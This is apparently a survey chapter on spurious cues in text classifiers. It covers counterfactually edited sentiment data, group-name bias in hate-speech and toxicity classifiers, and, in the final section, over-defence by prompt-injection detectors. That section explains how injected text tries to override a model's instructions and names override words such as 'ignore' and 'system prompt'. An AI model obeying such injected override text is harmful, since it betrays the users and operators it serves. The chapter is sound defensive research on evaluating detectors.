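Edited examples can also go into the training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers $0.65 per edit to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews without making unnecessary changes. Counterfactually augmented data consist of the original examples and their edited versions.

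When workers rewrite a review to reverse its opinion, they usually leave words such as "romantic" and "horror" unchanged. Each of these words then appears in both the positive and the negative version, so it no longer predicts the label. The table shows the results for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that gives each word a weight.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, edited | BERT, originals | BERT, edited |
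|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

In a training set of 3,400 reviews, replacing half of the originals with edited versions raised BERT's accuracy on edited reviews by 9 points and lowered its accuracy on originals by 1.7 points. Adding the edited reviews to 19,000 originals did not lower accuracy on originals. The SVM trained only on originals did no better than guessing on edited reviews, and training it on eleven times as many originals raised its accuracy on them by only ten points.

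The same workers edited the training and test reviews, so part of the gain could come from learning how these workers write. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, comparing training on augmented data with training on the same number of original reviews. The augmented data gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

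The method has worked less well in natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit SNLI pairs by changing either the premise or the hypothesis. BERT trained on 3,300 pairs with edited premises got only 50.1% of pairs with edited hypotheses right, compared with 59.5% when trained on half as many unedited pairs. Training on one kind of edit did not carry over to the other. A 2020 paper by William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman (cited in *Competency Problems* by Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) reports in its title that counterfactually augmented SNLI data yield no better generalisation than unaugmented data.

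The words that workers inserted may partly explain the difference. To make reviews positive, they often added "great", "best" and "amazing", which also express approval on Yelp and Amazon. In the inference data, workers most often inserted words such as "people", "man" and "sitting", which have no fixed connection with entailment.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Kaushik and colleagues left it to the workers to decide which words matter. *Competency Problems* proposes a general answer: in a language-understanding task, no single word should predict the label. With two labels, this means that for every word i,

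$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where x_i = 1 means that the word occurs in the text. A task that satisfies this condition is a competency problem. By this standard, even the link between "amazing" and positive reviews is spurious. Reviewers can write "amazing" in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, and a competent reader decides from the whole context. The link in real reviews reflects how often people happen to use the word in each way.

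The paper also supplies a test for words that break the condition, which it calls artefacts. Let n be the number of times a word occurs, p̂ the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ the share we would expect if the word had no connection with the label:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose 60% of the reviews containing "Spielberg" are positive, in a collection where half of all reviews are. If the name occurs in 100 reviews, its z-score is 2.0. If it occurs in 1,000, the z-score is 6.3. Testing thousands of words will produce some large values by chance, so the threshold must be high. For the 28,000 different words in SNLI, the researchers' correction for multiple tests sets it at about 5. At that threshold, the name would count as an artefact if it occurred in 1,000 reviews but not if it occurred in 100, although its link to positive reviews is equally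 strong in both cases.

The test finds common words that lean slightly toward a label, which a ranking by strength of association would miss, but in a large enough collection it also flags leanings too slight to matter. To find out whether models relied on the flagged words, the researchers gave the models one word at a time as input. A model trained on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The researchers note that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

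### What edits do to artefacts

The same framework predicts when editing will remove an artefact. Let q be the share of positive reviews among those containing "Spielberg", and suppose that editors leave the name in place. Let s, the edit sensitivity, be the probability that an edit reverses the label, and assume that it doesn't depend on the original label. The positive share among the edited reviews is then

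$$q' = (1-s)\,q + s\,(1-q)$$

If two thirds of the original reviews are positive and every edit reverses the label, q′ is one third. The edited reviews then have an artefact of the same size in the opposite direction, and only the combined collection is balanced. If half of the edits reverse the label, q′ is one half whatever the starting share, so the edited reviews are balanced on their own. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers edits to the word itself, but the proof assumes a strong form of independence that they doubt human editors can achieve.

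They checked the prediction on two of the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median sensitivity across words was 0.43, and nearly all the artefacts disappeared in the edited questions. In the film reviews, the median was 1.00, and the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as the originals.

The words editors insert also become surface cues, because an editor who adds "great" is nearly always making the review positive. In Kaushik and colleagues' results, an SVM trained and tested on edited reviews scored 91.2%, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on originals. Individual words therefore predicted the label better after editing. BERT could also tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the editing had left recognisable traces.

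### The dispute over balancing

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that correlation with the label can't by itself distinguish "Spielberg" from "amazing". He used a toy grammar that produces sentences such as "The pizza was delicious". If reviewers in some collection like pizza, perhaps 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any of them leaves the sentiment unchanged. If writers negate exactly half of their sentences of each sentiment, "wasn't delicious" is as common as "was delicious". "Delicious" then no longer predicts the label and would pass the z-test, but replacing it with "disappointing" still reverses the sentiment of every sentence it occurs in.

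So whether a word predicts the label doesn't show whether it affects the label. Eisenstein concludes that people need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are dangerous. For example, we know that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who the actors are. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and adds that features the label does depend on are the more common kind in language tasks. A repair that made a classifier ignore such features would damage it.

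Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, criticise balancing as a remedy for shortcut learning. Their first argument is that balancing single words is not enough. For example, a training set of four texts might label "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the words are balanced. A classifier can still memorise the pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". We could balance pairs of words as well, then triples, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the classifier has nothing left to learn from.

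Schwartz and Stanovsky argue, second, that balancing removes knowledge a model should have. Texts leave most of their context unstated, so readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These defaults sometimes fail, but a reader without them would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some shortcuts. They suggest giving models more context, letting them decline to answer when context is missing, and relying less on training with large labelled datasets.

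The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues concede that the link between "amazing" and praise helps a system sort film reviews, but they want to remove it to test understanding. For someone worried about false positives in use, Eisenstein's distinction is more practical. "Amazing" is a genuine feature that context can override, so a classifier should learn both the word and its exceptions. Since the cue "Spielberg" expresses no opinion, balancing it across positive and negative reviews removes no evidence of what the reviewer thought.

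### Who writes the edits, and in which direction

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets, because they know what it is supposed to test. Experts and crowd workers edited the same film reviews, so their versions can be roughly compared. BERT trained on the original reviews scored 88.3% on the crowd workers' versions and 84.2% on the experts', a difference of about 20 reviews in 488. The expert editing took three people about 70 hours for 588 reviews. Expert editing doesn't protect against cues the editors didn't think of, which require a different kind of search.

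Programs can write edits more cheaply than crowd workers. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) compares training on the crowd's edits with training on automatic ones, including those from a method that finds the words responsible for a label and replaces them with antonyms. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues considered label-reversing edits very hard to automate, because automating them usually requires a model that can already perform the task. General-purpose language models have made this less of an obstacle for short film reviews. Wan and colleagues (2025) and Kasa and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite texts in a different style while keeping the label. Reversing the label is riskier, because a rewrite that fails to change the opinion enters the test with the wrong label. People who haven't seen the intended labels would need to check the rewrites, and a classifier trained to tell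 rewrites from originals, like Kaushik and colleagues' BERT, would show how recognisable the rewrites are.

Whoever writes them, the direction of the edits decides whether a shortcut shows up as lost precision or lost recall. Suppose a classifier gets every pivot right but keeps its old answer on 16% of the edited versions, roughly BERT's error rate on them. With one edit for each of 100 pivots, the results are:

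| Pivots | Edited versions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positive | 100 negative | 86.2% | 100% |
| 100 negative | 100 positive | 100% | 84.0% |
| 50 positive, 50 negative | 50 negative, 50 positive | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The published accuracy for the film reviews combines both directions, so it doesn't reveal how many of BERT's errors were false positives.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that reverses the correct label, from invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect it. The edited film reviews are all sensitivity tests, so they also can't reveal a classifier that changes its answer after any edit. If it got the original reviews right, it would have perfect consistency. Detecting this flaw requires invariance tests, such as replacing "Spielberg" with "Seagal" in a review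 that praises the film.

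## Hate-speech classifiers and the names of groups

People who attack a group in online comments usually name it, so a classifier can learn to treat words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "black" as cues for abuse, just as one trained on film reviews can learn to treat "Spielberg" as a cue for praise. A classifier that relies on these words flags harmless comments by and about the people moderation is meant to protect.

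In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Names of groups appeared disproportionately often in the toxic training comments, and early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

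The link between a group's name and the label "hate speech" can be very strong. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, and found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled "hate speech".

### Dialect and the annotators

A classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a cue even when all the training labels are correct, but when the cue is a dialect, the labels themselves may be wrong. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that toxicity labels in widely used datasets correlated with features of African American English (recounted in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*). Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Annotators were significantly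 less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

An ordinary held-out test can't reveal this problem, however many examples of the dialect it contains. If annotators mislabelled harmless tweets as offensive, the test counts the classifier's false positives as correct. Finding the error requires new labels from people who know the dialect. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang that its annotators judged harmless. Hate-speech detectors still rated slang from African-American and Latine communities as more toxic than slang not linked to a particular ethnic group.

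### Templates and three AUC measures

Dixon and colleagues measured the effect of a name by filling sentence templates with the names of different groups. If two sentences differ only in the name, any difference in score must come from the name. Templates are short and artificial, though, so researchers also needed measures that work on real comments.

Most of these metrics are based on the AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses three versions, which differ in whether the toxic comments, the harmless ones or both name a given group. The last column gives values for an invented classifier.

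| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | name the group | name the group | 92% |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | don't name it | name it | 64% |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | name it | don't name it | 99% |

In the example, toxic comments score 2 points higher than harmless ones on average, and scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. The group's name adds 1.5 points to any comment. If d is the difference between the two averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the AUC is

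$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

In the subgroup AUC, the name raises the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments equally, so d stays at 2. The name reduces d to 0.5 in the BPSN AUC and raises it to 3.5 in the BNSP AUC. A low BPSN AUC with a high BNSP AUC therefore suggests that the classifier treats the name as a sign of toxicity.

Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in both classifiers they tested on real comments, and it was stronger than on synthetic sentences. Subgroup AUC was also low, meaning the classifiers were worse at telling toxic from harmless among comments about a group. Adding the same amount to the score of every comment that names the group can't explain this. Among short comments about a group, one classifier gave toxic and harmless ones almost the same range of scores.

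An older measure, pinned AUC, tests the classifier on a mix of comments, half about the group and half from the whole collection. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) does not use it because uneven distributions can distort the result.

### HateCheck

In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee complained that systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to criticise it.

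The set has 29 tests with 3,728 short texts. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and altered spellings. The other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hate, each a minimal edit of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" from "I hate immigrants". Many texts come from templates filled with the names of seven groups. Five annotators checked each text. The researchers removed every text on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same template.

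They tested two BERT classifiers, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective (from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw) and SiftNinja (from Two Hat). The table shows how often each one flagged harmless texts as hateful.

| Harmless text | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement naming a group ("I live with two …") | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
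| Positive statement naming a group ("I love …") | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate without quoting it | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 61% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| Swearing that targets nobody | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Abuse of objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower") | 12% | 15% | 5% | 0% |

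The first BERT classifier comes closest to treating a group's name alone as a sign of hate speech. It flagged 79% of neutral statements that named a group but only 12% of abusive statements about objects. The second BERT classifier has the same architecture but flagged about half as many of the neutral statements, so the difference comes largely from the training data.

Perspective let most neutral statements through but flagged 84% of the texts that quoted hate to denounce it. It seems to have relied on hateful phrases about groups, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Counter-speech is therefore harder to protect from false positives than neutral mentions are, because it contains nearly everything that hate speech contains. Swearing caused almost no errors, perhaps because it is so common in ordinary tweets that the training data included many non-hateful examples.

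SiftNinja flagged 13.4% of the harmless texts, compared with 51.8% for Perspective, but it caught only 9.0% of the hateful ones, compared with 89.5%. A text that SiftNinja flagged was less likely to be hateful than one picked at random from the set, so its low false-positive rates don't mean that it was better at telling hateful texts from harmless ones.

As with contrast sets, a failed test doesn't show why the model failed. Röttger and colleagues say the cause could be gaps in the training data or a limit of the architecture.

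### Five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table compares two of the four datasets they used. Most of the hate in HateXplain is explicit, while ToxiGen consists largely of machine-generated statements that express hate indirectly.

| Service | HateXplain, harmless texts flagged | HateXplain, hateful texts missed | ToxiGen, harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen, hateful texts missed |
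|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's last figure is doubtful. ToxiGen was balanced in this audit, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% would imply that OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

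Perspective had low precision on HateXplain and low recall on ToxiGen. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, its precision would be 65% on HateXplain and 95% on ToxiGen. Its recall was 79% on HateXplain and 25% on ToxiGen. The collections differ in source, length and labelling as well as wording, so these rates alone can't show that names of groups were the cue.

Researchers tested the cue more directly by replacing the name of a marginalised group in a sentence with the name of a dominant one. For most groups, the marginalised name got the higher hate score, and the difference was larger in harmless sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Words for Latin American people often scored lower than "white".

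In the other experiment, they used SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution to a score by masking words in different combinations. The words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen included "gay" and "muslim", while "lucky" and "health" contributed most to its misses. The researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. They attributed between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of a service's false positives to a group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence, and 6% to 9% to counter-speech. Among the misses, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and 8% to 15% described the target in words the service did not recognise. By this count, names alone explain only a minority of the errors. However, the researchers could see which words SHAP had highlighted, and they agreed with each other only moderately well.

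### False positives without an offensive word

A classifier can also produce many false positives on texts that lack the suspected cue. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o comments that people had labelled harmless and asked whether each was toxic. They used a smaller model to sort the comments by whether they contained an insult, slur or swear word. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

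| Collection | Flagged, with an offensive word | Flagged, without one | Share of all false positives without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% | 70% |

An offensive word made a false positive five to nine times as likely. But most false positives in Civil Comments contained no offensive word, because 95% of the harmless comments there had none. Removing the influence of offensive words would have left GPT-4o with at least 70% of its false positives on Civil Comments.

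The researchers looked for other influences on false positives in three more models. They put an introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, saying that someone had made the comment in a discussion. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 0.98% of the comments when the introduction was neutral and 2.14% when it mentioned politics and a Republican. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were 0.60% and 0.76%. A separate analysis of the situations that the models generated as background for each comment linked false positives more strongly to politics than to race. In these models, the topic of a discussion may affect false positives more than the name of an ethnic group does.

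### The same sentence about different groups

The strength of the evidence that a classifier relies on group names depends on what researchers compare. If harmless comments that mention one group include more borderline cases than those that mention another, the first group's false-positive rate will be higher even if the classifier ignores the name.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed this difference by using the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. For each template, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from the error for one group, then averaged the results. They tested four language models from Chinese developers in September 2026.

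The model GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of this gap came from the mix of test sentences. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people contained them. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

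Gaps in missed hate speech did not disappear in the same way. The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably close the gap. The meaning of a sentence may change with the group named, since "woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, whereas a speaker who says "trans person" has chosen to mention the group. But that can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which refers to women in general.

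These results weaken the version of the shortcut explanation in which a classifier treats some groups' names as much stronger signs of hate than others, but they don't test the version in which any group's name is a cue. A classifier that added the same amount to its score for all seven groups would have no excess errors in this experiment, however many harmless sentences it flagged. Testing this would require pairs such as "I live with two immigrants" and "I live with two colleagues".

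However, all four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) of at least 95.3%, so their false-positive rate on HateCheck's harmless texts can't exceed 9.4%. Both BERT classifiers and Perspective had flagged more than half of those texts. Even MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which Wang and Song single out for its errors on quoted hate, flagged only 27 (16%) of the 173 counter-speech texts that contain a quotation. These results are indirect evidence that a general cue, if the models have one, rarely decides the answer on such sentences. But HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen its texts in training.

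The missed statements about women may reflect a different shortcut, in which a group's name counts as evidence against hate. If the hostile remarks about "that woman" in a model's training data come mostly from personal quarrels labeled non-hateful, the model could learn to treat the word as a cue for that label. This would explain the errors, but the experiment can't confirm it.

### Training methods that protect small groups

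The simplest fix is to change the training data. Borkan and colleagues examined a classifier whose developers had adjusted this data so that short comments containing certain group names were toxic about as often as other short comments. Bias had been worst in short comments, and the adjustment reduced it there to roughly the level in comments generally.

Other methods keep the data but change how much each example counts. They usually group training comments by the name mentioned and the label, so harmless comments about Muslims form one group and toxic comments about Muslims another. They usually aim for high worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

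- *Reweighting* gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. With N examples in G groups, an example from a group of size n gets the weight N/(Gn). Among 160,000 comments in 20 groups, each comment in a group of 400 would have a weight of 20.
- *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training. After each batch, it multiplies the weight of group g by exp(ηL), where L is that group's current loss and η is a small constant, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.001, a group whose loss stays 0.5 above another's gains 65% in weight relative to it over 1,000 batches.
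- *Just Train Twice* needs no group labels for the training data. Developers train a classifier briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second classifier on data in which those examples count many times over. The method assumes that the first classifier's errors are mostly counterexamples to the cue.
- *Last-layer retraining* starts from a normally trained network. Developers keep its activations fixed and retrain only the final linear layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This can work only if the activations already represent the genuine feature.

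The assumption behind Just Train Twice fails if the first classifier memorises the exceptions, as seems to have happened in Singh's experiment with planted capitals.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, compared standard training, reweighting and Group DRO on 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, using DistilBERT. With standard training, accuracy was about 95% on comments that named no group but only about 75% on comments that mentioned white people. The other two methods changed the ranking of comments much more than the errors:

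| Measure, comments mentioning white people | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 78.0% | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| BNSP AUC | 94.8% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Error rate above that for comments naming no group | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Harmless comments given a toxicity probability above 99% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups, and BNSP AUC fell for every group with enough toxic comments to measure it. Subgroup AUC hardly changed. We would expect this if the methods had mainly reduced how much a group's name raises the toxicity score, without making the classifier better at recognising toxic comments about that group. At a threshold of 0.5, the extra error for white people did not shrink. For gay and lesbian people, it fell from 16.5 points to 12.6 with reweighting and 13.7 with Group DRO.

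The last row matters for platforms that automatically remove only comments with a very high toxicity probability. With standard training, none of the harmless comments about white people, Muslims or gay and lesbian people had a toxicity probability above 99%. With the other two methods, 1.5% to 4.3% did.

### Calibration and abstention

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the comments it rates as 80% likely to be toxic should be toxic. Surana measured the average gap between the two. With standard training, it was 1.3 points overall, but 8.7 points for comments about white people and 14.4 for those about Jewish people. Some of this comes from sample size, because the test set had only 83 comments about Jewish people, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a gap on so few.

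Surana tested the training methods on the same comments, so small samples don't explain the differences between them. Reweighting raised the calibration mismatch for white people to 25.7 points. Group DRO left no clear difference between groups, but mainly because it made calibration poor everywhere. Even on comments that named no group, the mismatch rose from 1.0 to 11.8 points.

Poor calibration undermines abstention, a common safeguard in which the classifier labels only the comments on which its confidence is high and people review the rest. With standard training, sending the least certain 30% of comments to people reduced the classifier's error rate on the remaining comments from 5.35% to 0.75%. With Group DRO, that error rate rose as more of the uncertain comments went to people, because the classifier's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

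Even with standard training, abstention helped some groups much less than others. When people reviewed 20% of all comments, the extra error for comments about Muslims fell from 9.3 points to 0.8, but for comments about white people it was still 13.5 points. The classifier made many of its mistakes about that group with high confidence, so human reviewers would never have received those comments.

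## Prompt-injection detectors that block harmless requests

In a prompt-injection attack, an attacker tries to override a language model's instructions with text typed into a chat or hidden in an email, web page or document that the model will read. Many applications therefore screen each input with a separate classifier that blocks suspected attacks before they reach the model. Researchers call it over-defence when such a classifier blocks harmless inputs because they look like attacks.

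The cues arise much as they do in hate-speech data. Many attacks tell the model to set aside its earlier instructions, so they contain words such as "ignore", "disregard" and "system prompt". The harmless training examples usually come from collections of everyday requests, which rarely mention a model's instructions. A detector can do well in training by treating these words as signs of an attack. But people who ask how injection works, or how to prevent it, use the same words, just as people who denounce hate speech quote it.

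### Harmless sentences with trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a probe set called NotInject to measure over-defence. They ranked the words in a collection of attacks by frequency, did the same for a collection of harmless texts, and calculated the difference between each word's two ranks:

$$\Delta r(w) = R_{\text{harmless}}(w) - R_{\text{attack}}(w)$$

Suppose "ignore" is the 40th most common word in the attacks and the 3,000th most common in the harmless texts. Its ranks differ by 2,960, which makes it a candidate trigger word. Rare words can also have large rank differences, because a few extra occurrences can move them up thousands of places. Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out irrelevant words. Three people with security expertise then rated how often the remaining words appear in attacks.

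Li and Liu then used GPT-4o-mini to write harmless sentences from a list of 113 trigger words. The resulting dataset, NotInject, has 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu checked them all by hand. NotInject contains no attacks, so they measured recall on other datasets. They also measured how often each detector flagged ordinary harmless texts. The false-positive rates below come from their published accuracies.

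| Detector | Ordinary harmless texts | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 53.2% |
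| GPT-4o, given instructions | 9.2% | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 28.3% |

The first three detectors flagged nearly every sentence in NotInject, but also about two thirds or more of the ordinary harmless texts, so trigger words can explain only part of their false positives. ProtectAI's detector provides better evidence of a shortcut because its false-positive rate rose from 13.8% on ordinary texts to 54.0% with three trigger words. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, flagged only one of the 339 sentences but missed most of the attacks.

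The subsets differ in the type of question as well as the number of trigger words. Everyday questions fall from 58 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word to 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. Some of the rise in false positives could therefore come from technical language. Adding trigger words to the same sentence one at a time would separate the two effects.

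### A repair that starts from single tokens

Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks. An early version flagged 24.8% of NotInject. They then added 435 generated attacks in formats with few existing examples, such as emails, tables and web pages. Recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the detector now flagged 35.7% of NotInject, even though the new attacks were less than 1% of the training data.

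To find the cues this detector had learned, Li and Liu gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged was probably a cue. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of these tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences added to its training data. The false-positive rate on NotInject fell to 12.7%, and recall rose slightly, to 77.4%. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the new data instead left the false-positive rate at 31.9%.

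Li and Liu call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", but their own results show a cost when they varied the number of added sentences:

| Harmless sentences added | False-positive rate on NotInject | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

They chose 1,000 because it gave the best average score on the test data, which probably makes the reported result a little too favourable. GPT-4o-mini wrote both NotInject and the added training sentences, following the same kind of instructions, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise that model's harmless sentences. On harmless texts from another benchmark, PINT, that resemble attacks, the repair lowered the false-positive rate only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

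### NotInject in 2026

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used NotInject to test eight guard models that detect harmful content in general. Granite flagged 2 of 113 sentences with one trigger word (1.77%), 6 of 113 with two (5.31%) and 12 of 113 with three (10.62%). ShieldGemma and the researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none.

LLaDA-Guard is a generative classifier that hides parts of a text and compares how well it can predict them under the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Lek and colleagues say this makes the model less dependent on alarming words. LLaDA-Guard had no false positives on NotInject, but this only weakly supports their explanation, because ShieldGemma also had none and it predicts the label directly. LLaDA-Guard still flagged 12.1% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a mosquito. The NotInject results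 also don't show that either model can detect prompt injection.

A detector can also get a near-perfect score on NotInject by training on part of it. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a linear classifier on two collections of attacks that contained few harmless texts. The classifier flagged 65.2% of NotInject. Adding NotInject examples to the training data cut that rate to 0.6% on held-out examples, but also lowered the F1 score on one of the attack collections from 0.770 to 0.730. As with BERT's perfect score on HANS after training on the same templates, the low rate may not carry over to harmless texts from other sources.

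### Security questions from public collections

For PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts from three public collections of conversations and instructions. They selected prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and prompt design, without checking whether any detector flagged them. They added 600 prompts written for the benchmark, in categories such as security education, technical documentation and role-play. Two annotators independently checked 200 of the 1,472 prompts and gave the same label to 199. The first annotator judged all but three clearly harmless, so wrong labels can't explain false-positive rates of 30% or more.

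These prompts form one of five stress sets. The others contain disguised attacks, a balanced selection of attack types, prompts from four specialist fields, and prompts in altered formats. Shire and Kim trained three detectors and tested them alongside two published injection detectors and two broader safety classifiers. They fixed each detector's threshold before running the stress tests. The table shows results at a threshold of 0.5. The DistilBERT and DeBERTa results are averages over five training runs.

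| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Public prompts flagged | Specially written prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
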